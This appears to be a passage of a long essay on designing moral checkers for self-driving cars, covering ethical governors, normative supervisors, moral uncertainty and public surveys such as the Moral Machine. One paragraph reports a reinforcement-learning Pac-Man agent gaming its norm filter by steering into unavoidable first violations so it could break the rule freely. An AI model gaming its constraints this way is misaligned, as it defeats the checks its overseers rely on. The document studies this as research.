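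It is less clear who should choose the values. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights, but they also want individual users to have a choice. These aims conflict because an owner who changes the weights changes the risk to people outside the car. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in a book that the public has to decide whom a car should save (reviewed in Hölzer 2025, *Enter Technico*).

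A system can also combine vetoing and ranking. A veto is easier to audit when at least one trajectory satisfies every hard constraint, and a ranking can choose the fallback when none does, much as EvoPlan's checker falls back on robustness.

| Method | When rules conflict | What an auditor can check | Who sets the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | May reject every trajectory, so the fallback decides | Whether the trajectory met each condition | Legislators, and the developers who turn laws into conditions |
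| Ranking | The car breaks less important rules to keep more important ones | The priorities, and whether a known alternative ranked higher | Whoever orders the rules; Censi and colleagues want regulation to settle safety and liability |
| Weighing | The car trades violations against each other | The arithmetic, and how the weights work out in sample cases | Whoever sets the weights; Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus |

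## Turning ethical theories into checkers

A planner that weighs constraints, such as Geisslinger's, blends several moral ideas into one number, so someone who cares about only one of them can't easily tell whether the car respected it. Each ethical theory could instead have its own checker. One module might apply utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Another might apply a duty-based theory such as Immanuel Kant's, and a third might apply virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do.

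The best argument for turning ethical theories into checkers is that nobody has to decide which theory is correct, a question philosophers have argued about for centuries. The theories agree on much of everyday conduct. Suppose a car edges up to an old man on a crossing to hurry him along. A utilitarian would object that his fear outweighs the few seconds saved, a Kantian that this is bullying, and a virtue ethicist that no considerate driver would do it. Checkers would be worth having even if they caught only plans that all three theories reject. People who hold a theory could also read and correct its module.

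### The ethical governor

The usual model for such a checker comes from military robotics. In 2009 Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it can stop the robot from attacking.

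The governor first turns sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares these with a set of prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the rules for the mission, and a set of obligations to attack certain targets. It allows an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Finally, it searches for the combination of weapon and release point that would cause the least collateral damage, and it stops the attack if even that damage is too great for the target's importance.

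Arkin's group demonstrated this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that spared both buildings, and it allowed the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

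Despite its name, the governor mostly enforces law. Its designers took the prohibitions from treaties and military orders, so the prototype shows how to enforce a written standard but not where a moral one would come from. The governor also has an easier fallback than a car does, because a drone can hold its fire and continue its mission.

### Testing a whole policy

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object that a governor checks only the immediate action. A car could make a series of acceptable turns and end up outside a school at closing time with no acceptable way to continue. They therefore check a policy, which specifies what the car will do in every state it might reach.

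Developers write the task and the ethics separately. The task model contains the map and the travel times. The "ethical context" contains the facts that a theory needs, such as a list of forbidden states. A "moral principle" ρ then classes every policy π as moral or immoral, and the computer solves

maximise *V*(π), subject to ρ(π) being true

where *V*(π) measures how well the policy does the task. The car gets the fastest policy among the moral ones, so the moral principle is a hard constraint. Svegliato and colleagues encoded three theories this way:

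- Divine command theory holds that an act is wrong if God forbids it. It becomes a list of forbidden states, and a policy passes only if it has no chance of entering any of them.
- The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, which can conflict. His theory becomes a list of duties with a penalty for neglecting each one, and a policy passes if its expected total penalty stays within a tolerance.
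- Virtue ethics becomes a set of trips by a moral exemplar. A policy passes if, in every state, it does something that the exemplar did in that state.

The tests used a simulated car that chose its roads and drove at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. Each road had a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. The "price of morality" is how much worse the best moral policy performs, based on travel time, than the best policy of any kind.

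| Theory and setting | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine commands: no speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Divine commands: also no driving at the limit among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Exemplar who drives at cautious speeds | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
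| Exemplar who also avoids highways and places full of students | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The stricter version of divine command theory and the simpler version of virtue ethics add exactly the same travel time on every route. This is because the same researchers wrote the list of forbidden states and the exemplar's trips, and the fastest driving that each allows is the same. The researchers took only the format from the theories and supplied the moral content themselves. For example, their list forbids driving at 35 mph in a 25 mph zone, but a believer in divine commands would want evidence that God forbids it.

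The encoding of Ross's theory has a different problem. For Ross, a duty gives way only to a stronger duty, but this car could neglect a duty just because it hadn't used up its tolerance. With a tolerance of 9, it sometimes sped on the first road when there were few pedestrians, and drove at the limit there when there were many. Svegliato and colleagues say that their encodings are simplified and may miss nuances of the theories. They leave utilitarianism and Kantianism to future work.

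Their evidence for keeping ethics separate from the task is better. They asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow some moral requirements, once by changing the reward for the task and once by filling in an ethical context. With the ethical context, every policy met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. With the changed reward, most policies either were too slow or broke the requirements. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the ethical context and 45 with the changed reward. Seven people is a small sample, but the difference is large.

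The method needs a model that lists every state the car could be in. Such a model is possible for choosing a route through a small town, but much harder to build for steering around a cyclist, where positions and speeds vary continuously. A checker on a real car would probably have to evaluate one trajectory at a time and, like the governor, could miss some later consequences.

### The normative supervisor

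*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor that filters a trained agent's actions. At each step, the supervisor receives the list of possible actions and removes those that break a norm. The agent then takes the remaining action it rates highest. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which combines the defeasible logic used for traffic rules with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission.

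Neufeld and colleagues tested their checker on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player can earn extra points by eating "scared" ghosts. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids eating them. The norm does not mention directions, so further rules connect it to the available moves. For example, if a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating a ghost. A moral checker for cars would need many such rules to say which speeds and distances count as endangering or intimidating a cyclist, and most of the moral disagreement would be about these rules. Neufeld and colleagues say that ethical and legal norms differ only in how they arise. The logic works the same way for both, so the same software could enforce the Highway Code.

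Over 100 games, an agent that had learned to eat ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none with it. It also won slightly more often with the supervisor, in 92 games instead of 87. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports a longer test in which the supervised agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. In nearly all of these cases, it was trapped between two ghosts and had no permitted move.

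When every action breaks a norm, the supervisor chooses the "lesser evil" by giving each action a score:

score = number of norms complied with − number of norms violated

Choosing the action that violates the fewest norms is simple to compute, but it counts every norm equally. Other things being equal, a car using this method would hit a pedestrian, which violates one norm, instead of crossing a solid line without signalling, which violates two. A car would need priorities like those in a rulebook. The logic can also express what to do after a violation. In one test, the researchers added a norm that Pac-Man must stand still if it does eat a ghost. Similarly, a car might be forbidden to hit anyone but required to brake as hard as possible if it is going to.

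The 2022 tests also showed two ways a filter and a trained agent can work badly together. The researchers tried to keep Pac-Man away from the pellets that make ghosts scared. When they put whole regions of the maze off limits, Pac-Man lost every game because it could no longer reach all the food. When they put only the pellets' own cells off limits, it could win, but won just 13.9% of games. One reason was that the agent had learned to play without the filter. It kept ranking a forbidden move first, and if its next choice was to stand still, it stood there until a ghost caught it. A car whose planner kept proposing the same forbidden overtake could get stuck behind a parked van in the same way.

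In the other case, the agent benefited from breaking the rules. A new norm allowed Pac-Man to eat ghosts freely after first breaking the ban. The agent trained under this norm got into more situations where the first violation was unavoidable. It broke the norm in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this kind of gaming "norm avoidance" and considers it a serious problem for this kind of design. Developers can reduce the danger by adding the checker after training, but the planner then doesn't learn what the checker will reject.

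### The Ethical Decision Head

All these systems rely on norms that people wrote. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead tried to learn moral behaviour from human judgments. Their component takes over when braking can no longer prevent a crash, and holds course, swerves left or swerves right. It is an emergency planner, but developers could use the same kind of network to evaluate another planner's proposals.

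The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. They described each scenario with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians on each of the three paths. A codebook gives two official answers for every scenario. The "utilitarian" answer is the path that hits the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer is always to hold course.

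Separately, two people from a college population with no training in ethics compared pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each trajectory a score *R*. The model assumes that the probability of a person preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))</sup>)

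If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Training adjusted the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The agent then learned to maximise a weighted sum of this score (weight 0.7) and a fixed safety reward (weight 0.3).

The resulting agent gave the utilitarian answer in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers trained the agent on the fixed reward alone, without the human feedback, its agreement with the utilitarian answer peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured inaction and self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the agent learned this preference.

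The results don't support a conclusion that strong. The utilitarian answer was to swerve left in 100 of the 200 scenarios, and the agent trained on human feedback never swerved left. A preference for inaction could explain why it swerved too little, but not why it often swerved right and never left. The researchers also say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings. If so, the agent learned the raters' mistakes and inconsistencies as well as their ethics. Counting how often the raters chose the utilitarian option would be the simplest way to find out what they preferred, but the paper doesn't include that count. Mbrice and colleagues also acknowledge that the finding is only about these two people.

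The 90.3% is less impressive than it looks. It is the best result during a training run, and it does not correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 40 or 200, so the researchers may not have measured it the same way as the 42.5%. The task was also easy. The agent received the number of pedestrians on each path and had to choose the path with the fewest, which one line of code could do without any training. The codebook's answer also leaves out the passengers, whom a utilitarian would count, and this matters a great deal when the question is whether the car should sacrifice them.

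The experiment illustrates that developers have to choose between training a checker on people's moral judgments and making it apply a particular theory. The raters picked whatever seemed more ethical to them, and nobody asked them to think like utilitarians.

### Whether a Kantian would accept the encoding

The agent trained on the Kantian answers learned to hold course in every scenario. Mbrice and colleagues treat this result only as a check that the training worked, because a network that didn't use its input would do equally well. They also describe holding course as a universal duty that follows from Kant's principle of never using people merely as a means, though few Kantians would agree.

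If five people are crossing the road ahead and the lane to the left is empty, the codebook's Kantian answer is to drive into them. But swerving would not use anyone as a means, and driving on would show complete disregard for the people ahead. Driving on also does badly on Kant's test of whether a person could will that everyone follow the same rule, because anyone might be one of the five.

The paper's second Kantian encoding, which is switched off by default, gives a penalty of 100 for swerving into a pedestrian and none for anything else. It would let the car swerve into the empty lane, so the two encodings disagree about a very simple case. The penalty is closer to what a Kantian might accept, but the researchers' reason for it is mistaken. They say that a car that swerves into a pedestrian uses that person as a means, but the swerve would work just as well if nobody were there. A car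 would use someone as a means if it steered into a cyclist to slow itself down. A Kantian could still object to the swerve because it moves a danger onto someone who was safe.

A better Kantian module would also have to deal with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport even though there is some chance of killing a pedestrian. An absolute ban on killing can't require a zero probability of killing, or nobody could drive. The natural solution is to set a maximum acceptable probability, but any particular number seems arbitrary, and small risks add up. If a checker accepts every overtake with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and a fleet makes a million overtakes just under that limit, the chance of at least one death is about 63%.

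The encyclopedia also describes a way to avoid thresholds by giving a violation a large but finite negative value. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −1,000 and the value of saving lives is capped at +100. Then saving any number of lives can't justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%. This may be a reasonable position, but it makes the duty a soft constraint, and the developers still have to choose the numbers.

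### Three ways to pass a cyclist

Even if each module represented its theory well, the modules would sometimes give conflicting results. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a country road, and other cars have queued behind the car. The law allows all the options below. The scores are invented and run from 0 for each theory's worst option to 10 for its best. A module accepts any option that scores at least 8. The percentages are credences, or degrees of belief in each theory.

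| Trajectory | Utilitarian (40%) | Duty (35%) | Virtue (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass: overtake now, leaving one metre | 10, accept | 0, veto | 0, veto |
| Wide pass: overtake now across the centre line, making an oncoming van slow down | 8, accept | 2, veto | 10, accept |
| Late pass: follow for two minutes and overtake where the road widens | 0, veto | 10, accept | 4, veto |

The utilitarian module adds up everyone's risks and delays. It counts the risk of the close pass as very small and the delay to the queue as large. The duty module rejects any plan that puts someone at extra risk to save other people time, so it rejects both the close pass, which adds risk for the cyclist, and the wide pass, which adds risk for the van driver. The virtue module compares each plan with what a considerate driver would do, and such a driver would neither crowd the cyclist nor hold up a long queue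 for two minutes.

Svegliato and colleagues suggest that developers might handle disagreements between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy every framework at once. Here, that would give each module a veto and leave no acceptable option, so the car would fall back on following the cyclist, even though two of the three modules had rejected a long wait. Adding modules makes the problem worse. If each one wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable plans, and their errors are independent, three modules together reject 27% of them and ten reject 65%.

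Developers could instead have the checker veto a plan only when every module rejects it. This rule fits the argument for moral checkers best, because it catches the plans that are unacceptable under every theory, such as intimidating the old man on the crossing. It would allow all three ways of passing the cyclist and let the planner choose. But one permissive module can disable the whole system. If a manufacturer added a module based only on the owner's interests, the car could do anything that suited the owner.

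Under majority rule, the wide pass wins by two votes to one. But the result depends on how developers divide the theories. If they split the duty module in two, one for cyclists and one for other drivers, and both rejected the wide pass, the vote would be tied.

### Weighing the theories by credence

Counting modules also treats a theory that almost nobody believes as equal to one that most people find convincing. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty would instead give each theory a credence. The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which in the example means the close pass. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe how this can go badly wrong. Someone might be 90% sure of utilitarianism but divide that credence equally among ten versions of it, leaving 9% for each. If they give the remaining 10% to egoism, the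 view that people should do whatever is best for themselves, they would have to follow egoism under this rule.

Choosing the option most likely to be acceptable avoids this problem, because the credences of similar theories add up. The wide pass wins with 65%. However, this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. It would favour an option that is slightly better under a theory with 51% credence, even if that option is a terrible wrong under another theory with 49% credence.

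MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a default rule that takes the stakes into account. It multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

- close pass: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 4.0
- wide pass: 0.40 × 8 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.4
- late pass: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.5

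The wide pass wins again, but only because every theory's scores happen to run from 0 to 10. Many theories determine how large one moral difference is compared with another, but have no unit of measurement. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, such a theory is described equally well if all its scores are multiplied by the same positive number. If the duty module's scores run from 0 to 20, the late pass gets 8.0 and the wide pass 7.1, so the car waits, even though the theories and the credences are the same.

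One response is to rescale the scores so that every theory gives its best option the same score and its worst option the same score, as the example does. But then an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the planner also considers passing the cyclist on the pavement. The utilitarian and virtue modules score this −10, far below anything else, while the duty module scores it 0 because it breaks the same prohibition as the close pass. After rescaling to 0–10, the utilitarian scores for the close, wide and late passes are 10, 9 and 5, and the virtue scores are 5, 10 and 7. The late pass now wins by 7.25 to 6.8. Newberry and Ord report that the most promising method is to equalise the variance of each theory's scores, but it gives the same reversal here. This is a practical problem for cars because the set of trajectories a planner considers varies from moment to moment,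 so a car's decision about overtaking could change because a bad option had appeared or disappeared.

Weighting by credence can also let an unlikely theory decide the outcome. If developers gave 1% credence to a theory that scored the wide pass at −10,000, that theory would lower the pass's total by 100 points, far more than the other theories could make up. Newberry and Ord call this fanaticism. Giving every module a veto has the same effect, because any theory can then block a plan, however low its credence.

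Newberry and Ord would replace the sum with an imaginary parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, the delegates negotiate and vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This protects minorities, because even a small group of delegates might win and so has bargaining power. If the delegates in the example reached no deal, the close pass would have a 40% chance, the late pass 35% and the wide pass 25%. The car would have to make this random choice only once for each cyclist. If it chose again ten times a second, it would almost certainly select the close pass within the first second.

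*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) analyzes the parliament using the mathematics of bargaining. A standard bargaining rule, from the mathematician John Nash, measures how much each side gains compared with having no deal, multiplies those gains together, and chooses the option with the largest product. If each theory would get its worst option without a deal, the products are 0 for the close pass, 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 for the wide pass and 0 for the late pass, so the wide pass wins. Doubling one theory's scores doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged, so the theories no longer need a common scale. But someone still has to decide what would happen without a deal, and that decision could change the winner.

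All the methods that use credences also need a source for them. In moral philosophy, credences belong to a person who is unsure what is right, and a car has no such beliefs. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) models society as a small number of classes of people with different moral preferences, and developers could use the size of each class as its weight. But the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reject the whole approach because they think what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on anyone's beliefs about them.

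In the cyclist example, a good driver would probably avoid the disagreement by waiting ten seconds for the van to go by and then passing wide. The cyclist would have plenty of room, the van would not have to slow down, and the wait would barely delay the queue, so all three modules could accept the plan. No method of combining verdicts can select this trajectory unless the planner proposes it. Arkin's governor reports which constraint an attack would have broken so that the robot can make a new plan, and moral checkers for cars could do the same. But if the oncoming traffic had no gaps, this plan would not be available and the modules would still disagree.

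## Why morality is hard to specify for a checker

Checkers built from ethical theories can disagree about something as routine as passing a cyclist. Sceptics see this as one sign that morality is too ill-defined for anyone to build a checker for it. "Ill-defined" can mean at least six things, and several of them are also true of traffic law, which engineers have partly encoded.

| Problem | Driving example | Does traffic law share it? |
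|---|---|---|
| Ethical theories disagree | Whether a car may brake hard for a dog when this slightly endangers its passenger | Hardly. A court can apply a statute without choosing a theory |
| People disagree | Residents want cars to crawl along their street, and commuters want them to drive at the limit | Yes, but a legislature votes and the result binds everyone |
| Moral terms are vague | How unlikely it must be that a child will run out before 30 km/h past a parked van is a "reasonable risk" | Yes, but courts decide disputed cases and later courts can follow them |
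| Answers shift with framing | An overtake that sounds fine as "99.9% safe" and reckless as "one crash in a thousand" | Partly. Wording can sway a judge or jury, but the text of the law stays the same |
| Sensors cannot detect the relevant facts | Whether a passenger who asks the car to hurry is injured or just late | Partly. Courts can hear evidence afterwards, and many rules depend on things a camera can see |
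| Nobody has a set of right answers | Whether a legal overtake in heavy rain wronged the cyclist | Much less. Statutes and rulings supply answers, though few for new situations |

The law's main advantage over morality is that it has a procedure for settling disputes. Legal terms can be as vague as moral ones, so an argument against moral checkers that relied only on vagueness would also rule out legal checkers. The case against moral checkers is strongest where moral theories conflict and where nobody can say which answers are right.

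Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) argue in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* that any single moral theory will eventually recommend something that many people find unacceptable. A car that minimised total damage, for example, would hit the cheaper of two cars if it had to hit one. Supporters of each theory have proposed amendments to avoid such results, but they disagree about them. Utilitarians still argue about how to measure well-being and whose to count.

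### What people approve of and what they would buy

If philosophers cannot agree, developers could ask the public. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about crashes in which a car cannot avoid harming someone. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In another survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

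People were much less keen to own such a car. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. Another 376 people tended to oppose a law requiring the sacrifice, even when it would save ten lives. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

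Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma. Most of their participants thought that cars should minimise deaths, but each had a reason to buy one that put its passengers first. A law requiring cars to minimise deaths could even increase deaths overall if it deterred people from using a technology that prevents most crashes.

This is less of a problem for specifying morality than it seems, because wanting to own a self-protective car is different from thinking it right, and the participants agreed fairly widely about what was right. The surveys are better evidence about who should choose the checker, since owners who could choose for themselves would probably pick a selfish one. Buying preferences may also have changed since 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car.

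### The Moral Machine

A much larger survey, the Moral Machine, is a website where visitors choose which of two groups a car with failed brakes will kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories. The website varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

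The researchers measured each preference as the difference between two probabilities of being spared. For age the difference was 0.49, so when visitors had to choose between the young and the old, they saved the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred saving humans over animals and more people over fewer. They weakly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers and keeping the car on course.

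Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for saving the young was much weaker.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, France and some territories with French influence. It had a stronger preference for saving the young, women and the physically fit, and a weaker one for saving humans over pets.

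People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were also more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

These differences are mostly in the strength of people's preferences. Almost half a million visitors also gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and splitting them by any of these did not reverse any of the nine preferences. A system that weighs constraints might need different weights in Japan and France, but both countries could use the same veto on swerving into a person to save a dog.

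The sample is huge but not representative, because visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive. The website also told visitors exactly who would die, which no car could know. And a government might refuse to enforce some of the preferences. For example, the preference for saving the young conflicts with German guidelines that prohibit choosing between people by age.

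### How the question changes the answer

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a person's sex or age should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of the questions. The first version forced a choice, and its results closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. The second version added the option of treating both groups equally, and 97.9% chose it on the question about men and women. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

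According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, the Moral Machine's researchers replied that the wording of the new option matters too, since there are two radically different ways to describe equal treatment. A second study by Bigman and Gray partly addresses this. They worded its third option to state openly that the car would decide who to save and who to kill, without considering personal features. Of 843 Americans, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore social status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people obeying the law.

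A checker trained on the Moral Machine's data would therefore prioritize women over men, while one trained on the other survey's data would ignore sex. The second survey is probably a better guide to what people want, because it let them reject the comparison. But researchers would not have found this difference if they had asked the question in only one way.

Answers also depend on which role people imagine themselves in. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports that people who imagined being passengers were more willing to sacrifice pedestrians than people who imagined being pedestrians were, with observers in between. Developers can reduce this bias by asking only observers, just as courts keep interested parties off juries.

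The law can shift moral judgments. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, Huang gave 952 American adults a story about a driverless car called Charlie. Charlie swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads toward two cyclists. It can carry on and seriously injure both of them, or steer into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger. Everyone read that Charlie chose the ditch, but Huang randomly varied what they read about the law.

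| What the law required | Charlie's choice was morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

The share of people who thought the sacrifice morally required was 14 percentage points higher when the law required minimising casualties than when it required protecting passengers. Huang suggests this could create a feedback loop, in which a law leads people to approve of what it requires, and their approval builds support for the law. This effect would also make a moral checker trained on people's judgments less independent of the legal checker, because some of those judgments would already reflect the law.

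The same table is fairly encouraging for a veto, however, because a veto depends only on whether an act is prohibited. Whatever the law required, at least 83% of participants thought that Charlie's choice was not prohibited. They disagreed much more about whether it was permissible or required, but that distinction doesn't affect a veto.

### Ordinary driving and missing facts

Disagreement about who should die may not carry over to everyday driving. A group at North Carolina State University has been studying decisions such as whether to run a red light when late for school. *NCSU researchers ditch 'trolley problem' to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions* (James, 2023) describes two versions of that scenario. In one, a caring parent brakes at a yellow light and gets the child to school on time. In the other, an abusive parent runs a red light and causes a crash. Further versions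 mix these features so that researchers can measure the effect of each.

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) used this method with professional ethicists and then with members of the public. They contacted nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal, and received 457 usable responses. About half of these ethicists read descriptions of the scenarios, and the rest watched computer-generated videos. They also rated how much they cared about character, duties and consequences. Ethicists who favoured different theories still tended to judge the driving similarly.

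This is the best evidence for a common reply to the sceptics, that people widely agree about ordinary cases even when they disagree about theory. But the experiment contrasted good drivers with bad ones, obeying rules with breaking them, and safe journeys with collisions. People can agree on such contrasts more easily than on whether a gap of 1.5 or 1.8 metres is enough for a nervous cyclist, which is the kind of question a checker would face more often.

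In these results, the driver's character had a strong and consistent effect on people's judgments, while the effects of obeying the rules and avoiding a collision were less robust. Switching from text to video also changed the effects, in mixed ways. Character is difficult to account for because a checker's input is a trajectory, and a kind parent's trajectory may be identical to a cruel one's. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's driving style, such as how sharply it accelerates and brakes, can stand in for character. If so, a checker would have to judge patterns over many minutes as well as the next few seconds of driving.

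Sensors can miss far more basic facts. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* that the software detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Perception has since improved, but many morally relevant facts are not visible at all, such as whether a driver is tailgating out of aggression or because of a medical emergency.

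Some of this difficulty disappears if the car should ignore the facts in question. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (Wilk, 2019) repeats the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. A car that considered age would need to estimate it correctly in an instant, while one that protected everyone equally would need only to recognise that both are people. Equal treatment is therefore easier to build, and most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted it. But a car that ignored age when choosing between victims might still need it to predict movement, because a child may be more likely to run into the road.

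### Testing without an answer key

Engineers can test a red-light checker by showing it cars that did and did not stop. To test a moral checker this way, they would need examples correctly labelled as right or wrong. Surveys and driving records supply plenty of labels, but sceptics deny that these labels show what is right. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that cars which learned from drivers would learn what is common instead of what is ethical. *Machine Ethics* makes the same objection to the Moral Machine, and points out that parents would be outraged if schools taught children to imitate the majority.

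Recent tests of language models show how this affects measurement. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas each and compared their preferences with those of the Moral Machine's visitors. Each set of nine preferences can be treated as a point in space, and *D* is the distance between a model's point and the human one. If *S* is the model's size, then roughly

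*D* ∝ *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human answers, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained about half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models. Nearly all the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

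But a closer match to human answers isn't clearly better. Those answers include preferences for saving women and the physically fit, which most people reject when they can choose equal treatment. A model that matched the answers perfectly would reproduce those preferences. Takemoto accepts that these dilemmas have no objective right answers and measures only agreement with people. In early tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer such dilemmas. Developers would have to decide how a checker should treat a refusal, since it is neither a veto nor an acceptance.

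Another way to test people's answers is to compare them with ethical theories. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* scored 51,122 Moral Machine visitors by how often their choices followed or broke each theory's principles. It left out gender, fitness and social status because the theories do not distinguish between people on those grounds. Leaving them out avoids treating prejudice as moral insight, but it assumes the theories are right to ignore them.

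Survey answers can still be evidence of what is right, though not proof. Philosophers routinely test theories against judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, a process that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Developers could similarly collect cases on which nearly all informed people agree after hearing the arguments, and count how many a checker gets wrong. This test would cover only clear cases, and it would carry over any mistake that everyone shares, much as many people once saw little wrong with driving home drunk.

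### Whether principles can capture moral judgment

Even with a reliable set of answers, there might be no rules that produce them. Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. He argues that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one situation and against it in another. For instance, stopping to let a pedestrian cross is usually considerate. But if a driver in the next lane cannot see the pedestrian and isn't slowing down, stopping may lead the pedestrian to walk into that car's path. A programmer could add an exception for roads with several lanes, but a particularist would expect that exception to have its own exceptions.

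Particularism is a bigger problem for rule-based checkers than for learned ones. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against it in 2000. They said that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible if the cases had no pattern in common. If there is a pattern, a network might learn it even when nobody can state it as a rule.

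Miles Brundage's *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014) argues more broadly that programming ethics into machines can never guarantee good behaviour, though it could make it more likely in some situations. This is because ethics is contested, computers have limited time and information, and the world is too complex to anticipate. A car with a tenth of a second to judge a trajectory cannot work out all the consequences, and it will sometimes meet a situation its developers never imagined.

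This is a good reason not to certify a car as moral merely for having a moral checker, but a weaker reason not to build one. Collision checkers cannot guarantee safety either, but the one on Toyota's test car prevented most of the simulated collisions.

A veto also requires much less than a full moral theory, which would have to rank every possible trajectory. The checker only has to reject trajectories that are clearly wrong, like the one that hurries the old man over the crossing. Developers could set it to reject a trajectory only if, say, 95% of a panel would object to it. Charlie's choice would then pass easily, and so would most of the plans that philosophers argue about. Particularists could accept such a checker as a useful rule of thumb, as long as someone reviewed its mistakes.

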